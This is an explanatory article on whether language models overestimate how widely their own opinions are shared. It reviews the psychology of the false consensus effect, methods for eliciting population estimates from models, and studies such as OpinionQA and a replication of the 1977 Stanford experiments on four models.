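# Do language models overestimate how widely their own opinions are shared?

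## What is the false consensus effect, and when is it an error?

The false consensus effect is a finding from social psychology that people who hold a view give higher estimates of its support than people who reject it. The effect is also relevant to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because users ask them both for their own views and for other people's. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether city centres should ban private cars, and the model answers yes. The user then asks what percentage of adults in the country would say yes, and the model answers 55%, but only 40% of those adults say yes in a survey.

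The "yes" is the model's stated opinion, meaning the answer it gives when someone asks for its own view. Using this term doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs as people do. The 55% is its population estimate, the share of a named group that it says holds the view. The 40% is the actual share, measured by a survey of people. The model therefore overestimates support for its own opinion by 15 percentage points. Projection, an error that leans towards the estimator's own opinion, would produce this pattern. So would outdated polling data, or a habit of answering close to 50% to any question. We can't tell which of these happened from a single wrong estimate, and psychologists had much the same difficulty when they studied people.

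### The Stanford experiments

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two options. In the supermarket story, a man reveals that a hidden crew has filmed the reader praising the shop, and asks for permission to use the film in a commercial. In the traffic story, a driver receives a speeding ticket with several wrong details and can either pay $20 by post or contest the charge in court. The other two stories were about a class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three, and a referendum on funding space exploration. The students first estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then said what they would do themselves.

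| Story and option | Students who chose it | Their estimate of its share | Estimate by students who rejected it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket: sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 points |
| Term paper: work individually | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 points |
| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 points |
| Space programme: vote for a cutback | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 points |

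The gap runs the same way in all four stories. The researchers then asked another 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, to check that the gap did not depend on hypothetical choices. Of the 40 students whose board read "Repent", half agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of students would do the same, while those who refused estimated that 23.3% would agree. The effect was less consistent in a questionnaire about traits, habits and expectations. The gap had the predicted direction on 32 of 34 items, but only half of the items passed even a lenient test of statistical significance, and everyday activities such as playing tennis showed almost no gap.

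Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mix with others who resemble them, so they see a skewed sample. Their own choice also comes to mind more easily than the alternative. The researchers also suggested that readers fill in details that a story leaves out. A reader who pictures a friendly interviewer outside the supermarket will be more willing to sign, and will also expect others to sign. In that case, the reader's choice and estimate both follow from how they picture the situation, and the choice does not cause the estimate.

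### A gap is not an overestimate

The term "false consensus effect" is often used for two different claims. The first is that people who choose A give a higher estimate of A's share than people who choose B do. Testing this only requires comparing the two groups' estimates. The second is that people who choose A overestimate A's actual share, and testing this requires knowing the actual share.

The term-paper story shows that a large false consensus effect can occur even when the majority underestimates its own support. Students who preferred to work individually made up 80% of the sample but estimated their share at 67.4%. Students who preferred teams gave individual work a much lower figure still, so the gap between the two groups' estimates was the largest of the four stories. In the space story, the 60% who opposed a cutback estimated their own share almost exactly, at 61%. The actual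 shares are rough because they come from only 80 students per story. Ross and colleagues had stressed that the effect was relative. They predicted only that a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers would think his choice less odd than everyone else does, even though he knows that few people would join him.

Later accounts often omit the qualification. *False Consensus Effect*, a recent teaching chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines the effect as overestimating how much others share one's beliefs. It also reports a 1985 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues, which pooled 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect. The meta-analysis used the relative definition, so its breadth is evidence for the gap but much weaker evidence of overestimation.

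People do overestimate how many others share their opinions, and those who hold minority views are the most prone to it. Brett Pelham, a social psychologist writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives the example of a student sample in which 30% believed that technologically capable alien life exists. The believers thought that about 60% of their peers agreed. People who hold a nearly universal view can't overestimate agreement by much, because almost everyone already agrees with them.

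### One's own choice as evidence

Robyn Dawes, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued from 1989 onwards that the gap need not involve any mistake in reasoning. Dawes (1999) restated the argument in *A message from psychologists to economists*, using a bag of red and blue chips. Two people want to know what proportion of the chips is blue. One draws a blue chip and the other a red one. Their best estimates should now differ because they have seen different evidence. If one draw should not change their estimates, then neither should the next, and even a sample of 100,000 chips would teach them nothing. Dawes argued that a person's own choice is likewise a sample of one from the population they belong to.

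The size of the justified gap follows from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Assume that before choosing, a person knows nothing about the share *p* of people who would choose A, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This is a uniform prior, and its average is 1/2. The person then chooses A. A high value of *p* makes that choice more likely than a low one does, so high values gain plausibility in proportion to *p*. The revised density is 2*p*, and the expected share is

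∫₀¹ *p* · 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

For someone who chose B, the revised density is 2(1 − *p*) and the expected share of A is 1/3. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) give Dawes's general rule that after seeing *k* of *n* people choose A, the best estimate of A's share is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With one observation, this gives 2/3 if that person chose A and 1/3 if they chose B.

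Two perfectly rational people who know nothing about a population beyond their own choices can therefore disagree by 33 points about the popularity of A, just because one chose A and the other chose B. All four gaps in the Stanford stories are smaller than that. Of the two signs that students actually had to wear, only "Repent" had a larger gap, at 40 points. At least one side must still be wrong about the actual share, but a wrong estimate from a small sample isn't evidence of faulty inference.

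The calculation generously assumes that the Stanford students knew nothing about their fellow students beyond their own answers, when they probably knew more. The more a person already knows about a group, the less one further answer should move the estimate. After 20 observations, for example, changing one of them shifts the result by only 1/22, or about 4.5 points. A gap of 20 points may therefore be too small for someone who knows nothing about the group and far too large for someone who knows a lot, and the 1977 data cannot show which of these describes the students.

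The argument applies only partly to language models because a model, unlike a student, does not belong to any human population. Its stated opinion depends on the human writing in its training data and on later training by its developer. That opinion may still carry some information about what people think, but there is no reason to count it as the opinion of one randomly chosen citizen.

### Testing for an effect that is truly false

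Dawes accepted that people could show a real bias by giving their own response too much weight, particularly compared with another person's. Krueger and Clement measured this bias across many questions for each person. They correlated whether the person agreed with each item with how far the person's estimate of agreement lay above or below the actual share. A positive correlation, which they called the truly false consensus effect, means that the person tends to overestimate agreement more, or underestimate it less, on items he or she endorses.

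Testing people on many questions instead of one addresses Dawes's objection. Suppose a typical member of the population follows the 2/3 and 1/3 rule on a large set of items whose actual shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The items this person endorses will have an average actual share of 2/3, because people endorse popular things more often than unpopular ones. The person's estimates for those items are also 2/3, so the errors average zero. For rejected items, the average actual share and the estimates are both 1/3, so the errors again average zero. Answers and errors are therefore uncorrelated when people use their own answers sensibly, but positively correlated when they rely on them too much.

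An example from the paper uses four film actors. Actors A and B each have 70% support among film-goers, and C and D each have 30%. One viewer likes A, B and C but not D. If the viewer guesses that support is 80% for each of the three favourites and 20% for D, the errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points, and they correlate at 0.66 with the viewer's own tastes. More cautious guesses of 60% and 40% give errors of −10, −10, +30 and +10, and a correlation of −0.17. Both sets of guesses rank the actors identically and rely on the viewer's own taste, but only the bolder set relies on it too much.

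In the main experiment, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated how many adults would agree with each. The average correlation between students' own answers and their errors was 0.16, which is modest but reliably above zero. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the correct figure after every estimate reduced it. Projection also made their estimates somewhat more accurate, because their own answers were the one useful clue they had, although they relied on it too much. The correlation between their estimates and the actual shares was only 0.07, and it fell to about zero when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

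In another of their experiments, participants estimated how many Stanford students had agreed to wear the sandwich board, then learned that 1, 3 and finally 20 students whom they had supposedly met by chance had all agreed. After 20 reports, a participant's own preference should hardly affect the estimate. But the estimates of those who would have worn the board and those who would not still differed by about 15 points, more than three times what a single answer could justify.

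Whether this reflects self-centredness is less certain. In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) used a strict definition based on Dawes's argument, under which the effect is false only if people give their own decision more weight than that of a random member of the same population. They put students into groups of four, let each decide whether to play a lottery, and paid €15 for an exact guess of how many of twelve students outside the group had chosen to play. When students were told how many members of their own group had played, all four had the same information, so their own choices should not have affected their estimates. In all but one of these groups, students gave their own choice too little weight, the opposite of a false consensus effect. Other students saw only their winnings, from which they could work out what the rest of their group had done, and the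 effect returned in every group. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that the cause is a failure to process information that takes some effort to extract, not egocentricity. Paying for accuracy is unlikely to explain the missing effect by itself, since contestants on an American game show who could win thousands of dollars still overestimated how many audience members knew the answers they knew themselves, as Pelham recounts for SPSP.

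### The projection weight

A simple formula makes it possible to talk about the strength of projection in people and models alike:

estimate = (1 − *w*) × actual share + *w* × own answer

The estimator's own answer is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The projection weight *w* runs from 0, where the estimate equals the actual share, to 1, where the estimator assumes that everyone agrees with it. For the car ban, the actual share is 40% and the model's answer is yes. With *w* = 0.25, the estimate is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 100% = 55%, so even a fairly small weight makes a minority view look like a majority view. With the same weight, a model that answered no would estimate support at 30%.

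An estimator who answers yes and gives that answer weight *w* overestimates the share of yes answers by *w* × (1 − actual share), so the same weight produces a larger error for unpopular views than for popular ones. When the actual share is 90%, a weight of 0.25 adds only 2.5 percentage points. The students who believed in alien life estimated that 60% shared their belief when 30% did, which would require a weight of about 0.43.

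The formula also predicts that the gap between the estimates of people who say yes and people who say no equals *w*, but a weight calculated from that gap doesn't necessarily measure error. In Dawes's calculation, the rational stranger's estimates of 2/3 and 1/3 would give a weight of 0.33, although that person made no error of reasoning and started from 50% because they didn't know the actual share. The formula is also incomplete because it implies that nobody underestimates support for their own side. For the term-paper story, a weight equal to the gap predicts that students who preferred individual work would put their share at 84%, but they said 67.4%. Something else lowered their estimates, and any attempt to measure projection has to separate it from such other errors.

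Underestimating how many people share one's own position is called false uniqueness. Psychologists find it mainly for desirable traits. For example, people with healthy habits tend to underestimate how many of their peers have them. In the formula, false uniqueness corresponds to a weight below zero. At *w* = −0.25, a model that favours the car ban would estimate support at 25% when it is actually 40%.

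## How do researchers measure a model's opinion and its estimate of other people's?

Calculating a projection weight requires three figures. A survey of people supplies the actual share, but the stated opinion and the population estimate have to come from the model, and both can change a great deal depending on how the researcher asks. Many studies of models and public opinion collect only one of the model's two figures because they have a different purpose, such as finding out whether a model can stand in for survey respondents.

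### Getting percentages out of a model

A survey result is a distribution, such as 40% yes and 60% no, but a model gives only one option when it answers a multiple-choice question once. Researchers can get a distribution from a model in several ways.

The most common method has been to read the model's answer probabilities. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researcher writes out a question with lettered options, stops where the answer should begin, and reads off the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. The researcher then ignores all other tokens and rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, illustrate this with a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes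 to gun violence. They prompted an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to answer as a Democrat. The logarithms of its probabilities were −0.6 for "A great deal", −0.8 for "A fair amount", and below −13 for the other two options. Since e^(−0.6) is 0.549 and e^(−0.8) is 0.449, the rescaled probabilities are 55% and 45%, and those of the other two options are close to zero.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, collected 50 answers per question. They used a temperature of 1, at which a model picks each token in proportion to its probability. With enough samples, the share of each answer comes close to its probability. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a 55–45 split would show up as 100–0.

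A third method is to ask for a sequence of answers in a single reply, such as 30 letters that represent 30 members of a group. Each letter depends on the ones before it, so the model can balance the sequence as it writes, which it can't do across separate conversations. Finally, the researcher can ask for percentages, and the model writes out a verbalised distribution, such as 40% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D.

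These methods can give very different results even when the prompt states the correct figure. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to the answers "heads" and "tails" were often far from the stated figure. Its results were much closer when it generated a sequence of 30 flips or stated percentages. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar difference for travel preferences. Repeated requests for one destination produced very few places, while a single request for a distribution produced 34 or 35.

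### Whose view does the answer describe?

Whether an answer is a stated opinion or a population estimate depends mainly on whom the question is about, not on the answer's format. The car ban from the previous section is an example.

| Question | Usual format | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Should city centres ban private cars? | Answer probabilities or repeated answers | The model's stated opinion |
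| Answer as a typical adult in this country: should city centres ban private cars? | Answer probabilities or repeated answers | A simulated answer from a group member |
| What percentage of adults in this country would say yes? | Verbalised distribution | The model's population estimate |

If a model's answer probabilities for the plain question are 55% yes and 45% no, the model would say yes in about 55 of 100 separate conversations. The 55% measures how consistently the model gives its stated opinion. Readers can easily mistake it for an estimate that 55% of people support the ban, because it looks like a survey result. A sequence of 30 answers on behalf of a named group comes closer to a population estimate, but it can only show percentages in steps of about 3 points.

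The simulated answer is harder to classify. In a persona prompt, researchers ask for one person's reply, and a model could reasonably give the group's most common answer every time. If 60% of a group opposes the ban, "opposed" is the best guess for each member, but 100 of those guesses would suggest that opposition is unanimous.

Small changes in wording can change what a question measures. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe their own behaviour, compared questions about what "you" would do with questions about a generic assistant. On the items where answers changed most, the model answered the "would you" version with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and a figure of exactly zero. When asked about a generic assistant, the same model estimated how often assistants behave that way. A question about a model's opinion could likewise elicit a frequency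 estimate if its wording allows both readings.

### Total variation distance

To score an estimate against a survey, researchers need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A common one is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages. In the car example, the survey gives 40% yes and 60% no, and the model estimates 55% and 45%. The distance is

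½ × (|0.55 − 0.40| + |0.45 − 0.60|) = ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

With two options, the distance is the size of the error in either option's share. With more options, it is the proportion of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Total variation distance ignores the direction of the error, which is a serious drawback for studying projection. Estimates of 55% and 25% support for the ban are both 0.15 away from the survey, but if the model favours the ban, the first leans towards its own opinion and the second leans away from it. Ranking models by total variation distance therefore shows which are most accurate, but not which of them project.

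### OpinionQA

The first large comparison between models and American opinion polls was OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 Pew Research Center polls run between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics from guns to family life, along with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by reading the probability each model gave to each answer, at first without naming any group.

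Santurkar and colleagues didn't use total variation distance, because most survey options have an order. Suppose that every respondent answers "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "Not at all", but the total variation distance is 1 in both cases. They used the Wasserstein distance instead, which also counts how many steps along the scale the answers have to move. In this example it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. The representativeness score divides this distance by its largest possible value, subtracts the result from 1 and averages over all questions:

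representativeness = average of [1 − distance / (number of options − 1)].

The two models would score 0.67 and 0 on this question, and a perfect match would score 1.

All nine models represented the US public less well than any of the 60 groups did. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained further on human feedback tended to do worse than models trained only to predict text, and OpenAI's feedback-trained models moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Text-davinci-003 was the most extreme, typically putting more than 99% of its probability on one option. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought it somewhat closer to that group, but the differences between well and poorly represented groups remained.

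These results describe models that are several generations old. They also cover only stated opinions (Santurkar and colleagues don't regard models as having opinions of their own). A model that expresses approval of President Biden 99% of the time poorly represents Americans, but it might still give the right figure if asked what share of Americans approved. OpinionQA provides two of the three figures needed for a projection weight, the model's answer and the actual share, but not the model's estimate of that share.

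### When the order of the options decides the answer

Answer probabilities may not measure even a stated opinion well. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models, from the small GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance, education and income, and the researchers had the answers of about 3.2 million people for comparison.

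All the models tended to choose the option labelled "A", and in small models this tendency was often strong enough to decide the answer. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could change GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female. To remove this effect, the researchers repeated each question with its options in different orders and averaged the results. The models trained only to predict text then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. Their answers were about as evenly split on whether a person had given birth in the past year, where most people say no, as on whether the person was male or female. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but didn't reliably match the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

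Near-uniform answers also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a model splits its answers 50–50 on every yes-or-no question, while one group splits 55–45 and another 90–10. The model's total variation distance is 0.05 from the first group and 0.40 from the second, so it seems to represent the first group much better, although its answers contain no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the opinion polls behind OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models trained only on text best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Those groups' answers are the closest to an even split within their categories of income, ideology and religion. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, are the furthest from an even split.

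Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when the order of the options changed. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the link between match and evenness both before and after they randomised the order. Before randomisation, however, three of the largest instruction-trained models did not follow the pattern on the Pew polls, so the explanation may not account for all of OpinionQA's findings about such models.

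What a census question measures in a model is also debatable. The prompts asked about "this person" without describing anyone, so the answers were neither the model's opinion nor an explicit estimate for the United States. An even split is a defensible reply to a question about a stranger. The researchers got similar results with other prompts, including one that asked the model to answer as if it lived in an American household. Their strongest evidence about opinions is that the pattern also held in the polls.

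Order effects could be mistaken for projection. Suppose "yes" comes first both when a researcher asks for the model's view of the car ban and when the researcher asks for percentages. If the model favours the first option in both cases, it will tend to answer yes and to overestimate the share of yes answers, so its estimate will lean towards its stated opinion only because of the order of the options. Other superficial features may have similar effects. Tjuatja and colleagues found that typing errors in a question, which don't noticeably change people's answers, significantly changed those of all nine models they tested.

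### Estimating a group is easier than imitating it

The coin experiment suggested that answer probabilities might understate what a model can report about a group. Meister and colleagues tested this on three sets of survey data. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, along with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. They took another 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results from many countries. For the third set, they asked 346 Americans to rate on a four-point scale how likely they were to read various books, 235 in all. The book ratings tested whether the results extended to tastes with no obvious political content.

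They described the target group to the model in two ways. A persona prompt named the group, for example by asking for an answer from a group of Democrats. A few-shot prompt also included five similar questions with the group's actual percentages as examples. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey answers across both kinds of prompt and all three datasets.

| Model | Verbalised distribution | Sequence of 30 answers | Answer probabilities |
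|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform guess, which gives every option the same percentage, would score 0.363. All the verbalised distributions scored better than this, while all the answer probabilities scored worse. GPT-4 looked like either one of the best models or the worst, depending only on how the researchers collected its answers.

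Much of GPT-4's poor score came from putting almost all the probability on one or two options. When Meister and colleagues flattened its answer probabilities, the distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. They used the survey answers to choose how much to flatten, so the correction shows the source of the error but can't be used without a survey. The same correction hardly helped Llama 3. Sequences add error of their own because 30 answers are a small sample. Even 30 random draws from the real distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

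*BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage in most newer general-purpose models, which were more accurate when they verbalised a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly. The main exceptions were models built to predict human behaviour. One, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it wrote percentages. Training can narrow the gap between the two methods. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gave models target percentages for each option in the prompt and measured how closely their sampled answers followed them. On questions from GlobalOpinionQA, training reduced a small Qwen model's median excess distance from the targets from 0.26 to 0.03.

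Naming the group also made a large difference. On the OpinionQA questions, GPT-4's verbalised distributions were on average 0.400 away from the groups' answers when the prompt named no group, slightly worse than a uniform guess at 0.381. A persona prompt cut this distance to 0.181. With examples, GPT-4's distance was almost the same, at 0.179, but Claude Opus's fell from 0.238 to 0.146.

The book ratings were harder to predict. With only a persona prompt, GPT-4's distance was 0.248, worse than the 0.223 for a uniform guess. This was partly because the models stereotyped people. On average, models answering as Democrats put the chance of "very unlikely to read" at 13%, when the real figure was 33%, and the chance of "very likely" at 25%, when it was 12%. The examples reduced this error and lowered GPT-4's distance to 0.208, still only a little better than the uniform guess, which does well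 here because people's ratings were fairly evenly spread.

### How people did on the same task

Meister and colleagues also gave the OpinionQA and book questions to paid online workers, who estimated the percentages for the same groups from the same kinds of prompt. The workers' estimates had an average distance of 0.250. On these two datasets, the verbalised distributions scored 0.204 for GPT-4, 0.219 for Claude Opus and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four of the five models, all but GPT-3.5 Turbo, were more accurate than the workers. Meister and colleagues did not find this very encouraging, since people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party and nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about others.

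The workers gave their own answer to each question before estimating the group's answers, while the Stanford students of 1977 estimated first. The workers' own answers could show whether their errors leaned towards their opinions, but the benchmark measures only the size of the errors. The models did not state their own opinions at all. GPT-4 estimated more accurately than the workers, with a score of 0.204 against their 0.250, but we can't tell from these scores whether it projected its own opinions more or less than they did.

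### "Behaviour" and "knowledge"

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) argue in *Speak vs. Know* that the success of verbalised distributions hides a mismatch between the percentages a model states and its answer probabilities. They had used verbalised distributions themselves in an earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). They now call the answer probabilities a model's "behaviour distribution", because these determine which option it picks, and the stated percentages its "knowledge distribution". They compared the two on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, using persona prompts such as "a typical respondent from Mongolia". On average across three models, the most likely option differed between the two distributions on 37% of the questions.

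They also compared how evenly the answers were spread, using normalised entropy, which is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when every option gets the same share. The human answers averaged 0.77, equivalent to a split of about 78–22 on a yes-or-no question. The models' verbalised distributions were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. For the Qwen model, the equivalent splits would be about 72–28 when verbalised and 97.5–2.5 in its answer probabilities.

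Either error could be mistaken for projection. Suppose people split 78–22 on a question. If a researcher treated answer probabilities as population estimates, a model that preferred the majority answer would appear to estimate that nearly everyone agreed with it. If the researcher used verbalised percentages, a model that preferred the minority answer would appear to overestimate its support by 6 points, but only because its percentages are too even on every question. The same error would make a model that preferred the majority answer appear to underestimate its support.

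Even spreads also explain a strange result for OLMo-3.1-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries and regions by how well they matched the model's verbalised distributions, using the same kind of score as OpinionQA, where 1 is a perfect match. Mongolia came second with 0.888, just behind the United States with 0.892, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers to the survey are close to evenly spread, so a uniform guess would already score 0.863 for Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States. The model improved on the uniform guess by 0.092 for the United States and by only 0.025 for Mongolia.

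The prompts behind this ranking also named no country. The model gave one set of percentages for people in general, and the researchers compared that set with all 66 places. Mongolia's position therefore isn't evidence that the model estimates Mongolian opinion well or shares Mongolian views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described the same effect for American groups, using answer probabilities instead of percentages stated by the model.

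The labels "behaviour" and "knowledge" are misleading for a study of projection. With a persona prompt, both distributions describe the group. The model is asked to simulate an answer from the group in one case and to give the distribution of the group's answers in the other, so neither reveals the model's own view. The 37% is therefore a disagreement between two ways of describing other people, not a gap between what models think and what they believe others think. Writing down percentages is also behaviour, and it is what a user sees after asking what share of people support a car ban. The percentages aren't necessarily knowledge either, since they can be wrong. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the likeliest option under each method was about equally close to the option that people chose most often, and the verbalised distributions did better because of their spread.

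Liu and colleagues propose mixing the answer probabilities with the verbalised distribution. Across six models, the mixture's most likely option matched that of the answer probabilities 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the verbalised distribution alone, but the total variation distance from survey answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia fell to tenth place for OLMo. Mixing may suit researchers who want simulated respondents whose answers agree with the model's percentages. It would be harmful for measuring projection, because the mixture has the same form as the projection formula, with a weight of *w* on the model's answer and 1 − *w* on its estimate. If the answer expresses the model's own view, mixing it in would add projection to an estimate that had none.

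### What a test of projection has to collect

A sound test needs both a model's stated opinion and its estimate of the population's opinions on the same question. To get the stated opinion, researchers should ask for the model's own view without assigning it a persona or naming a group, repeat the question with the options in different orders, and record refusals separately. If the answer changes with the order, the model has no stable opinion on that question that could bias its estimate.

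A verbalised distribution is the most suitable format for the population estimate. The question should name the survey's population and year, and use the same wording and options as the survey. The order of the options should vary independently of the order used when asking for the model's own opinion, so that a preference for the first option can't affect both answers in the same way.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) comes close to this design, because it asked models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. But a yes or no answer about most people is less informative than a percentage, since estimates of 55% and 95% both become a yes.

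The researcher then has to record whether each estimate is too high or too low and compare these errors with the model's own answers over many questions, as Krueger and Clement did with their students. The set should include questions on which the model sides with a minority, because otherwise projection would be hard to distinguish from a general tendency to exaggerate majorities. The researcher can also ask for the opinion and the estimate in separate conversations, so that neither answer is in the model's context when it gives the other. Psychologists can't do this with people, who remember their first answer when giving the second.

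## Do models show the effect in the experiment designed for people?

The most direct test of the false consensus effect in language models reuses the four stories from the 1977 Stanford experiment. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) gave the stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all available in early 2024, and concluded that all four models show the effect. Their results show that an opinion already present in a conversation can change a model's estimate of what other people would do. The results are much weaker evidence that models project their own opinions, because the researchers chose the opinions in the main test.

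Choi and colleagues knew of only one earlier test, a 2024 study of medical questions by Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Schmidgall's team told the model in its prompts that most of its colleagues believed a particular answer. This tests whether a model goes along with a reported consensus, whereas the false consensus effect concerns how many others it expects to share its opinion.

### From prompt to gap

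The researchers created 40 student characters, ten for each combination of two genders and two backgrounds, Korean and European American. Each character was a few lines of instructions with the person's name, gender, culture and status as an undergraduate.

In the supermarket story, for example, the researchers gave the model a character, such as James Smith, and told it that a film crew wanted to use his praise of the shop in a commercial. They asked whether he should sign the release and told the model to answer with one of the two options, without reasons. They then inserted "Sign release" into the conversation as if the model had written it, rather than letting it choose, and asked what percentage of his peers would take each option. They repeated the procedure with the same character and the opposite answer.

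Each model gave 80 estimates per story, one for each combination of 40 characters and two assigned answers. When the assigned answer was "Sign release", GPT-4 estimated on average that 60.3% of peers would sign. When it was the opposite, the average was 52.0%, a gap of 8.3 points. The table gives the gaps for all four stories, in percentage points, beside those of the Stanford students.

| Story and option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students in 1977 |
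|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: work individually | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket: sign the release | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme: vote for a cutback | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The human gap for the space story is 8.9 points. Choi and colleagues list it as 17.2 points, from estimates of 65.7% and 48.5%, but those are the students' averages over all four stories. The gaps of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 are therefore about twice the human gap, and Claude's is about equal to it, though the paper describes Claude's as smaller.

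None of the gaps is negative, and 12 of the 16 are statistically significant. Every model's average gap is smaller than the students', but the gaps vary widely between stories. Mixtral has both the largest gap in the table and one of the smallest.

The significance tests don't show how general the effect is. The researchers used a temperature of 0, and the characters differed only in name, gender and culture, so many of the answers were identical. In the term-paper story, Claude estimated that 60% of peers would work individually when that was the assigned answer, and 40% when the assigned answer was to work in a team. It gave the same two estimates for all 40 characters. The test treats these as 80 separate observations, although they are closer to two observations repeated 40 times. Even LLaMA 2's gap of 1 point in the supermarket story counts as significant.

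The characters' background made a difference in some cases. In the supermarket story, GPT-4's gap was 15.5 points for Korean characters and 1.0 for European American ones, and Claude's gaps were 31.0 and 20.0. In 2019, Incheol Choi and Oona Cha found a difference in the same direction among real students, with gaps of 39.3 points for Koreans and 8.9 for Americans. But the direction reversed for Claude in the space story, where its gap was 1.0 for Korean characters and 17.3 for European American ones. Gender made a significant difference in only 2 of 16 comparisons.

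Some of the estimates look more like stock answers than judgements about students. In the term-paper story, Claude estimated that 60% would choose the assigned option, whichever option that was, and GPT-4 did the same in the space story. In the traffic story, Claude and LLaMA 2 estimated that 70% would pay the fine regardless of the assigned answer. Choi and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that safety training reduced the gaps in this story because a model might treat contesting a ticket as defying the law. Alternatively, the models may predict that most people would pay $20 to avoid going to court, and a single inserted answer may not be enough to change that prediction.

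### Whose opinion is it?

Choi and colleagues assigned the answers because the models' own answers rarely varied. When the models could choose, all 40 characters made the same choice in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, which left no second group to compare. GPT-4, for example, always chose to write the paper individually, sign the release and contest the ticket.

Assigning the model an answer has an advantage over the original experiment, where a Stanford student's choice and estimate could both follow from how the student pictured the scene. In the model experiment, the two prompts differ only in the inserted answer, so that answer must have caused the gap. A preference for the first option can't explain the gap, because the options appear in the same order in both prompts.

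But this cause is text in the conversation, not the model's own preference. Mixtral never signed the release when it could choose freely, yet it estimated that 76.3% of peers would sign if the conversation contained the answer "Sign release", and 35.8% if it contained the opposite. Mixtral's own preference was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The main test therefore measures how sensitive a model's estimate is to an opinion in the prompt. Even the free choices are not quite stated opinions in the sense used here, because the model was answering as a student character. Unlike the Stanford students, the models also always made their estimates with a choice already in the conversation.

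Some shift may be reasonable for a student character. By Dawes's calculation, a gap of up to 33 points is reasonable for someone with no other information, and only Mixtral's gap in the supermarket story is larger.

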